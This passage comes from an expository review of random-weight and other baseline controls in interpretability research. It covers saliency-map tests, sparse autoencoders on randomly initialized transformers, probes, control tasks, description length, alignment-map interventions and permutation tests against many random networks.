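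The efficient version skips the cascade and compares the original network with a fully random one. It sorts each map's pixel values into 100 bins, calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram and scores the method by

(ξ_random − ξ_original) / ξ_original

The score is the fractional rise in the map's entropy, so a rise from 3.0 to 3.6 gives 0.2. The idea is that a faithful map should become less orderly when the network does. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient by this score, the reverse of the original result.

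However, a histogram ignores where the pixels are. If randomization moved all the highlighted pixels from a bird to the background without changing their values, the score would be zero despite the completely different map. The efficient version also didn't always put randomly generated maps last, although it ranked them lower than the original test did.

Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of all three tests by checking how each responded to small and large disturbances. One of the new versions came first in all 16 combinations of task and explanation methods, but often by less than the variation between runs. The best score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Every explanation method they examined changed at least somewhat under randomization, so all of them passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. No explanation method was consistently best across tasks.

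Researchers still use these tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing them as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after, so a map with every sign reversed would count as unchanged. Resetting a fixed number of layers also makes models of different sizes hard to compare, since ten layers are more than half of an 18-layer network but less than a tenth of a 152-layer one.

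*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* reports different results for cascades and for shuffling one layer at a time. In both top-down and bottom-up cascades, its maps had correlations between −0.24 and 0.30 with the originals. Shuffling one layer at a time gave correlations of about 0.1 for the first three layers and between 0.32 and 0.92 for the other eight. A correlation of 0.92 could mean that the explanation doesn't depend on a layer that affects the model's output, or that the layer hardly affects the output. Measuring how much each shuffle changed the output would distinguish the two.

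## A disputed case: sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find out what a language model has learned. Since 2023, several groups have tested this method with random-weight controls, and their results seem to conflict. Early experiments found clear differences between trained and random networks, while later experiments found very small differences. But the groups randomized different things and measured different properties of the SAE features.

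### How the autoencoder and its score work

A language model may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the activations. This arrangement, called superposition, works if only a few features are active at once. An SAE tries to recover the directions from a layer's activations x in two steps:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a much longer list z, with one number for each of the SAE's features, and the function f sets almost all of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring x̂ close to x. In one common version, f keeps only the k largest numbers. An SAE with 32,768 features and k = 32 rebuilds each activation pattern from only 32 of its directions.

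Explained variance is the share of the variation in x that x̂ reproduces. It measures how closely x̂ matches x, not whether the features mean anything. An SAE has too many features for people to inspect, so the research group EleutherAI publishes open-source tools that describe and score them automatically. The group estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with its tools, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

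Heap and colleagues mainly use a scoring method called fuzzing:

1. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describes what the feature responds to.
2. The software marks words in a set of passages. In some passages the marked words activate the feature, and in others they don't.
3. A language model reads the description and judges which markings are right.
4. The score is the AUC of these judgments, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

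A feature that responds to a single word can score as well as one that responds to a complicated idea.

### Two early comparisons

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and on a version with random weights. The interpretability scores differed clearly between the two networks. Many of the random network's features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of these features. They concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the token distribution alone would.

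In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs from board games in that a feature that only tracks a rare word, such as "serendipitous", already looks meaningful because the word has a meaning of its own. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't necessarily correspond to any rare item in the input. An SAE would therefore find less meaningful structure in a chess network that merely passes its input along.

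### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues first published their results in January 2025, under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and revised them in January 2026. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model
- moment-matched weights throughout, including the embeddings
- moment-matched weights with the trained embedding and output tables
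- the step-0 checkpoint
- the trained model with random noise in place of its token embeddings, drawn anew each time a token appears.

They trained a separate SAE for each layer they examined in each version, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had k = 32 and 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions. They then scored 100 randomly chosen features per SAE.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the noise-input version stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew, which is consistent with the clear difference Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer transformer. Scores fell with layer depth in models of up to 410 million parameters, but showed no overall decline in the 1-billion-parameter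 model.

The number of features might help explain the effect of model size. The SAEs for the smallest model had 32,768 features, too few to give each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary its own, while those for the largest had 262,144. But the standard metrics changed little when Heap and colleagues varied the number of features from 12,288 to 98,304 on the 160-million-parameter model, so feature count is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

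The score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained a deliberately small SAE, with twice as many features as dimensions and k = 4. Its reconstructions were clearly worse than those of the full-sized SAEs, but its interpretability scores were similar.

The noise-input version is a very loose control for claims about learning. It keeps all the trained weights above the embeddings but removes the information about which token is which. A researcher who used only this control would have found a large gap and might have credited it to learned concepts, even though a random network given the real tokens would have scored about as well as the trained one.

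### What token entropy adds

Heap and colleagues expected the random networks' features to be simpler, so they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Let p_t be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, in the passages used to write its description. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

It is zero if the feature responds to only one token. If the activation is spread evenly over eight tokens, it is three times as high as for two.

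For the largest model, they list the score and entropy of two randomly chosen features at each of eight layers. Averaging these over the lower layers (0 to 12) and the upper layers (16 to 28) gives a rough comparison, with eight features behind each number:

| Version | Score, lower layers | Score, upper layers | Entropy, lower layers | Entropy, upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
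| Moment-matched, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Moment-matched throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Trained, noise inputs | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The entropy of the trained model's features rises with depth, while the random networks' features continue to respond mostly to single tokens. The full samples show the same pattern. High entropy alone isn't evidence of abstraction, because the noise-input version has it too. But some of the trained model's features have both high entropy and a high score, which means they respond to many different tokens and a description can predict when they do. In the random networks, scores tend to fall as entropy rises.

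Individual features show why the average score misses this. One feature in layer 28 of the trained model responds to pieces of text about Procter & Gamble. The language model described it as "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and it scored only 0.71. A feature in the same layer of a random network responds to the ampersand and scored 1.00. At step 0, another feature responds to the letters "old", including those inside "Bartholdy" and "Euromold". The description, that the token indicates age, is wrong for both names, but the feature scored 0.97 because a judge only has to find the letters.

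At least one of the listed descriptions doesn't fit its examples at all. It mentions polite expressions of gratitude and has a score of 0.95, but the examples all contain the letters "cou". This could be a mistake in compiling the list, but it is another reason to read the examples as well as the scores.

### Why moment matching came closer than step 0

On the other SAE metrics, the moment-matched networks resembled the trained model more than the step-0 checkpoint did. The difference was clearest in larger models and in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the SAE's feature activations. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because moment matching preserves the changes that training makes to the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer.

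The explanation is plausible because the L1 norm depends directly on scale. If a layer's activations double and the SAE's decoder directions stay the same length, the L1 norm doubles, whatever the features mean. A gap in L1 norm between the trained model and its step-0 checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that training created new features. The interpretability score is less sensitive to scale, because the judge only has to identify where a feature is active.

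Keeping the trained embeddings made little difference to the interpretability scores. Both moment-matched versions averaged 0.87 over all 16 listed features. A high score therefore doesn't seem to require an embedding table that contains knowledge about words. It may be enough for each token to have the same vector every time it appears, even if that vector is random.

### Sparse structure without training

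Heap and colleagues propose two reasons why SAEs work so well on random networks. One is that the input is already in superposition and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input is x = Dz + e, where z is a list of mostly inactive features, the columns of D are their directions and e is a little noise. After multiplication by a random matrix W,

Wx = (WD)z + We

The same sparse features remain, but their directions are now WD, and an SAE can be trained to look for those directions instead. In a small demonstration with three sparse features stored in two dimensions, the structure also remained after the data passed through a random network with a nonlinear step.

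The other possibility is that random layers make activations sparser. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. An SAE could represent the structured data much more sparsely than the noise at the same explained variance. The difference was much smaller after both passed through a random two-layer network, which suggests that the network's outputs were fairly sparse regardless of the input. Pretrained word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through such a network.

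Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Preservation seems the better explanation for the interpretability scores. A judge can predict where a feature is active only if the feature corresponds to something in the text, and sparsity alone doesn't ensure that. Token identity is sparse, since each position holds only one of about 50,000 possible tokens. A transformer's skip connections carry token identity to later layers even when every layer is random. Added sparsity could still help explain why the SAEs reconstructed the random networks' activations so well.

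### Replies to the first version

The first version prompted a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, in which several commenters defended SAEs. One argued that random networks score well because they still produce single-token features, which are the easiest kind to describe. The commenter pointed out that all three features sampled from the random network in the paper's appendix were of this kind, and said that an SAE trained on a random transformer wouldn't find a feature that tracks a token's position in the text. Another comment blamed the evaluation methods and predicted that features from random networks would be "qualitatively much worse" than those from real language models.

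The entropy results support the single-token explanation, and Heap and colleagues accept it in their revised paper. They say that SAEs may well capture information specific to trained transformers, and that they are criticizing average scores. The new title is about metrics rather than SAEs themselves. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how surprising the result is. Some commenters noted that Anthropic had tested random weights in 2023, and one wasn't surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

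Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the features directly instead of their scores. They trained SAEs on the smallest Pythia model and on a randomized version that kept its trained embeddings. Average explained variance was similar, at 0.75 and 0.71. They paired features that were active on the same tokens and tested whether the features' directions were arranged the same way in both networks. The arrangements showed very little similarity, even at the same layer.

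This suggests that similar scores can come from different features, but the evidence is limited. Only about 1% of the feature pairs passed the researchers' filters. Two SAEs trained on the same trained model from different random starting points were also only moderately similar, averaging 0.38 at matching layers on a measure that gives 1 when an SAE is compared with itself. Some of the difference between the trained and random networks may therefore come from variation between SAE training runs.

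### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, and SAEs with 73,728 features. They tested three restricted SAEs:

- Frozen decoder: each feature's direction is random and fixed, while the encoder learns.
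- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move during training, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and fixed, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The headline results compare the best restricted SAE on each test with a fully trained one. The scores were 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Interpretability is how accurately a language model guesses which passages activate a feature. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates examples with some property, such as positive sentiment, from those without it, and measures how accurately that feature predicts the property. The editing test swaps feature values between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model then places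 Paris in Japan while still getting other facts about Paris right.

No single restricted SAE achieved all three of those scores. These are the averages over three training runs for one type of SAE:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

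Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the restricted SAEs match the fully trained ones. Across three layers in two language models, full training gave significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. In layer 19 of Gemma, one type of SAE scored 0.81 on probing when fully trained and at most 0.74 when restricted. The results better support the weaker claim that an SAE can get most of the way to a good score with large parts of it random.

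### How random were the restricted autoencoders?

The interpretability result of 0.87 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which can learn more than its name suggests. If r is a feature's random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the rule allows the feature to move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

The feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any direction the language model uses, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine of 0.8 or more to a given feature of the model, so the decoder can't match that feature closely, but it can still learn to point partly toward it. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the feature can still reach a cosine of 0.31. The probing score then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing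 score from 0.73 to 0.68.

The encoder is also free to learn in both decoder controls, and it alone determines when a feature is active, which is what the interpretability and probing scores depend on. Freezing only the decoder therefore can't test the claim that the SAE learned when its features should be active. The control is too tight because it keeps the learning that the claim is about, so a small gap is expected even if the claim is true. Freezing the encoder removes that learning, so it is a better test. The frozen-encoder control did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

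The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.50 that guessing gives. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the SAE, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. If the activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given concept's direction, but if they varied in only 50 dimensions, it would be about 0.55. A test that selects the best feature can therefore find a reasonably good one without the encoder learning anything, provided the language model's activations make the concept prominent.

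### Two different claims

The two kinds of experiment randomize different parts of the same procedure:

| Experiment | Language model | Autoencoder | What a small gap counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | Random | Fully trained | The score depends on what the language model learned |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Partly random | The score depends on what the autoencoder learned |

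Either gap can be small while the other is large. Suppose a trained language model represents positive sentiment along one prominent direction. A random encoder with thousands of features will probably include one that overlaps with that direction, so randomizing the SAE would hardly lower the probing score. Randomizing the language model might lower it a lot, because the prominent direction would disappear. The reverse could happen for a feature that responds to the word "papers". A fully trained SAE can find that feature in a random language model, but most features of a random encoder would respond to a mixture of words.

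Neither experiment's result can therefore confirm or refute the other's. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test whether their language models had learned anything, and Heap and colleagues always fitted the SAE to each random network, much as researchers fit a flexible alignment map to brain data. A frozen encoder on a random language model would give both experiments a useful baseline, because neither the encoder nor the language model would have learned anything.

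Randomizing the language model is the relevant control for a claim that a particular feature reflects what the model learned. The Procter & Gamble feature is a better candidate for such a claim than the ampersand feature, because the random networks easily produced features like the ampersand one. A researcher could test the claim by searching the random networks' SAEs for a feature that responds to the same range of passages. Finding none would support the claim, but showing that the language model uses the feature would still require an intervention.

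Neither control is enough to support a claim that the SAE has found the language model's own features, because nobody has a list of the true features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also used artificial data, built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all from the most common features.

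The fourth type, which keeps the k largest activations for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while another type found only 3 of the 3,200. Heap and colleagues used this fourth type, but its success may not carry over to language models. Its restricted versions were again competitive with the fully trained one on Gemma's activations, and the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them, but not how often this happens in a language model.

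## Measuring the gap between trained and random networks

Even a control that suits the claim can give a misleading gap, because the gap also depends on the readout and on how researchers compare the scores.

A flexible enough probe can score the same on a trained and a random network. If a layer produces different activations for every input, a large probe with enough training data can learn any labeling of the inputs, whatever the network's weights. In the invented example, a linear probe scores 82% on the trained network and 75% on the random one. If the remaining errors in the labels cap accuracy at 90%, a large nonlinear probe might reach 90% on both, which would hide the fact that training made the property easier for a linear probe to read.

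Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared small and large probes on ELMo and on Proj0, the random recurrent layer above ELMo's trained word layer. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Task and probe | Proj0 | ELMo, first layer | ELMo, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 96.3 | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.1 | 97.3 | 97.0 |
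| Which word each word depends on, bilinear | 79.9 | 89.7 | 84.5 |
| Which word each word depends on, one hidden layer | 86.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 |

A bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a single matrix. With the larger probe, the gap between ELMo's first layer and the random network shrinks from 0.9 to 0.2 points on parts of speech and from 9.8 to 6.0 points on dependencies. ELMo's second layer also scores slightly below the random network on parts of speech.

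### Matching any network to any algorithm

Intervening on the network doesn't avoid this problem. An interchange intervention tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a sentence introduces Ann and Bob and ends "Bob gave a pen to", so the next word should be "Ann". One algorithm for this task stores a single variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and outputs the other name. The test goes as follows:

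1. Run the network on this base sentence and on a source sentence in which the variable has the other value.
2. Pass one layer's activations for each sentence through an alignment map, an invertible function that turns them into a new list of numbers. A fixed part of the list stands for the variable.
3. Replace that part of the base sentence's list with the same part of the source's.
4. Reverse the map, put the result back into the network and check whether it now answers "Bob", as the algorithm would.

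Interchange accuracy is the share of such tests that the network passes. Researchers train the alignment map, usually a rotation, to raise this accuracy, so the map is a readout and can be too flexible, like a probe.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, it can match any network to any algorithm perfectly. The theorem has five assumptions:

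- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network already solves the task.

The map can act roughly as a lookup table. After the swap, one part of the list identifies the source sentence and the rest identifies the base sentence. The reversed map can send each combination to activations that produce the right answer, even if the network doesn't compute the variable.

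The fifth assumption excludes random networks, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the name task. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size, although none of them could do the task. Accuracy was lower on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task. A researcher who looked only at this score would conclude that training had made these two models less like the algorithm.

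On the largest model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training, so its score did not distinguish the trained network from the random one. Simpler maps did show a difference. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed, and a linear map came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance, which began to improve around training step 3,000.

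To compare a trained network with a random one, researchers can plot the score against the complexity of the readout for each. If the curves meet only at the complex end, training made the information simpler to extract, and the plot shows how much simpler. Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to decide how complex a readout should be, but the random network's curve makes that choice less important for claims about training. At any complexity where the random network already scores 100%, a perfect score on the trained network is no evidence of learning.

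Testing on new kinds of examples is another useful check. When the training and test sentences used different names, the maps did badly, so their success had depended on names in the training sentences.

### Restricted readouts

The simplest fix for an overly flexible readout is to restrict it, as freezing part of a sparse autoencoder does. A linear map, for example, can't act as a lookup table, but it can still find features that a network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Parasite Features* with a made-up grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear function of just two dimensions. Using it to swap in activations from a sentence about a woman made a Pythia model favor plural verbs. The model has one direction that separates men from women and another that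 makes plural verbs more likely, and the map had connected the two.

They found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B. Using the same kind of map, they seemed to find a variable for carrying the one, because swapping in a "no carry" value changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But deleting the two dimensions involved lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs. The model therefore hardly needs those two dimensions, although networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

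A random-weight control might not reveal this problem. With random weights, there may be no direction that reliably changes the verb, so a linear map would fail on the control and produce a large gap between the trained and random networks. The made-up rule is a better check because it tests how well the map can do on a trained network when the claim is known to be false.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks provide a similar baseline for probes by replacing the real labels with random ones that a probe can only memorize. In the part-of-speech control task, each word has the same random tag in every sentence. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

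The linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, didn't reliably raise selectivity. The simplest probe isn't always the best choice, since the dependency results above suggest that a bilinear probe misses some information about sentence structure.

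Selectivity also distinguishes the trained network from the random one. With linear probes, ELMo's second layer scores only 0.3 points higher than Proj0 in accuracy but 10.8 points higher in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe on the second layer has to rely on more than the identity of each word. That is plausible, but almost all of the 10.8 points come from the random tags, on which the probes scored 65.2% for ELMo and 75.7% for Proj0. A probe would also score lower on the random tags if the layer had merely lost information about word identity, so the difference in selectivity doesn't measure how much grammar the network learned.

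Proj0's selectivity is 20.6 points, so high selectivity doesn't show that training was responsible either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property, but an untrained network's representation can genuinely encode it too.

A weakness of the method is that control accuracy doesn't measure only the probe's capacity, since it differed by 10.5 points between two networks with the same probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a prompt-based probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that representations contain no information about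 random tags, because they usually contain the word's identity, which determines its random tag.

Control labels work best when they follow the easiest shortcut in the data, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier positions in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

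### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine two people who both have the network's activations, and ask how many bits the one who has the labels must send for the other to recover them. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so the message is short when the probe is confident and correct.

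The sender and receiver also have to learn the probe. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the first few labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits for each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far before each new block, until every label has been sent.

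For example, suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, sent in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits. With the trained network, the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9 after the first block, and further examples don't improve it. Each later label takes 0.152 bits, so the total is 237 bits. With the random network, the probability is only 0.6 after the first block but reaches 0.9 after the second. The middle block then takes 221 bits instead of 46, and the total is 412. Both probes end up equally good, but the probe on the random network needs more examples to get there. Zhang and Bowman found the same difference by giving their probe 1% of the data, while description length summarizes performance across all the dataset sizes in one number.

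Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and to the version with random orthonormal matrices above the trained word layer. The table gives accuracy and online code length, in thousands of bits, for the word layer alone and for the first layer above it.

| Task | Word layer alone | Random layer above it | Trained layer above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
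| Phrase types | 75.9%, 1,149 | 77.6%, 1,081 | 86.4%, 570 |
| Dependency types | 80.9%, 175 | 90.3%, 106 | 94.0%, 74 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1%, 381 | 84.4%, 365 | 91.9%, 212 |

On parts of speech, the random network is only 2.1 points less accurate than the trained one, but its code is 53% longer. The two measures agree more closely when the word layer is the baseline. Random weights account for 68% of the trained layer's improvement in accuracy over the word layer and 62% of its reduction in code length. The choice of measure matters more for semantic roles, where random weights account for 31% of the improvement in accuracy but only 9% of the reduction in code length.

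Voita and Titov say that the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one does. This holds for the compression ratio, which is the length of a code that uses no probe divided by the length of the actual code, but not for the bits saved on parts of speech or dependency types. Bits are easier to interpret in this comparison because the savings can be added together.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the probe's random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers, which scored 97.48% and 97.31% with one seed and 97.38% and 97.48% with another, but their description lengths stayed well apart. Description length still depends on the number of examples, the block sizes and the type of probe, so these have to be the same for the trained network and its control.

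### Testing against many random networks

Even with a suitable readout, the gap could be due to chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because they tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

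*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats this mistake with a fully randomized BERT. It averages each layer's activations over the words of 300 sentences from film reviews, finds the main directions along which the averages vary, and correlates each direction with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05, as expected, because about 5 in 100 unrelated directions will pass such a test by chance. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove them. A probe on the same network also scores above chance, but the correction may not remove that result, because a random network does pass on information about the words.

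The paper's solution is to compare the trained network with many random ones. Researchers draw B random networks, fit the readout separately to each and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to place anywhere in a ranking with the random networks. With 19 random networks, it would come first by chance 1 time in 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. If one random network matches or beats it, p is 2/20, or 0.10. Getting p down to 0.01 takes at least 99 random networks. Someone who tests 12 layers and divides the 0.05 threshold by 12 to correct for multiple comparisons needs at least 239.

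The paper compared probes on pretrained BERT with probes on 100 random networks, across three tasks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better. The sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since the probes had only 1,000 sentences and BERT's advantage grew in the later layers. But it does show that a probe beating chance on this task is not evidence that the network learned anything.

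The third task was predicting the locations of places from a small Pythia model. The control kept the trained embeddings and randomized the layers above them. By the last layers, the pretrained model was about 25 standard deviations ahead of the random networks, partly because the random networks differed so little from one another. For example, if random networks score 75.0% on average with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a trained network that scores 77.5% is 25 standard deviations ahead but only 2.5 points better. Researchers should therefore report the gap itself alongside the p-value.

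### One trained network is a sample of one

Drawing more random networks helps measure precisely how random networks vary, but not how much trained ones do. The test above can support the claim that a particular trained BERT differs from random networks. Supporting the claim that training a BERT generally has this effect requires several training runs, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples.

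If scores vary between training runs with standard deviation s₁ and between random networks with standard deviation s₂, the standard error of the average gap over n₁ trained and n₂ random networks is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points across trained networks (s₁) and 1 point across random ones (s₂). With one trained network and 100 random ones, the standard error of the gap is 3.0 points, and researchers can't estimate it because a single training run gives no information about s₁. With five of each, it is 1.4 points. Four more training runs therefore reduce the standard error far more than 95 more random draws, though they also take far more compute. For a large language model, the only practical option may be to limit the claim to the one trained network.

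The choice of test examples also makes the gap uncertain. Suppose the invented scores of 82% and 75% come from 200 test sentences. Because both networks saw the same sentences, researchers can use a paired calculation. If only the trained network was right on 22 sentences and only the untrained one on 8, the 95% interval for the gap is about 2 to 12 points. Treating the scores as separate samples would give a wider interval of about −1 to 15 points. For other scores, such as correlations with brain activity, researchers can get a similar interval by repeatedly resampling the stimuli and recomputing both scores on each sample.

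### Choosing the best layer

Many papers report the score of a network's best layer. This score is inflated, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors layers that scored well by chance. If 12 layers all have a true score of 75% and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will average about 76.6%. With 24 layers, it will average about 76.9%. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the control's average layer would therefore produce a gap even if training had no effect.

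*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows the same effect in comparisons between two models. The usual score is the highest similarity between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. When both models' layers contained only noise, this score rose with the number of layers. Correcting the maximum solved the problem, but correcting the similarity of each pair of layers separately didn't. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects the maximum by shuffling one model's inputs, in the same order for every layer, and searching all the pairs of layers again for the highest similarity.

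A fair comparison requires choosing the best layer of each random network by the same rule as for the trained one. Using the trained network's best layer for both can understate the control's score. In the Pythia experiment, a probe on the embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 38%. A comparison at the last layer would attribute that 7-point difference to training, even though the probe got the higher score from the control's first layer. Choosing each network's layer on one set of examples and scoring it on another is better still, because it also removes the inflation from picking the highest of several scores.

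The same applies to any other choice researchers make after seeing scores. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), which compares directions across language models, a control with randomly chosen coordinates scored 0.495, partly because the score was the best of four. The directions of interest scored 0.958 under the same best-of-four rule, so the selection can't explain their lead. Choosing between readouts can also bias the result, for example if researchers report only the one with the larger gap when RSA and ridge regression disagree, as they did about the visual cortex.

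### Using the strictest control

When several controls suit a claim, the trained network should beat all of them. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The study examined scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how the model arranges genes in its activations, such as whether genes that regulate each other are close together.

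The controls weren't random-weight networks. They were randomized versions of the data, including

- activations shuffled across genes
- randomly permuted labels for which genes regulate each other
- a network of neighboring genes, rewired so that each gene keeps its number of neighbors
- labels permuted only among pairs of genes with similar joint activity.

The strictest test took the 95th percentile of the scores under each kind of control and required the real score to exceed the highest of these percentiles. About 27 findings were positive under their main control, but fewer than 15 passed the strictest test. In a final audit, the real score exceeded the highest threshold by 0.012 on average in immune tissue, but fell below it by 0.008 and 0.023 in two sets of lung data.

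One finding shows how a conclusion can depend on a single control. Genes seemed to form loops in the activations. The loops were significant in 11 of 12 layers in lung data when compared with shuffled activations, but in none of 24 tests when compared with rewired neighbors. This seems to suggest that the loops don't depend on exactly which genes are neighbors, because rewiring changes the neighbors and the real data still didn't differ significantly from the rewired data. Kendiukhov, however, concludes that the loops do depend on exactly which genes are neighbors.

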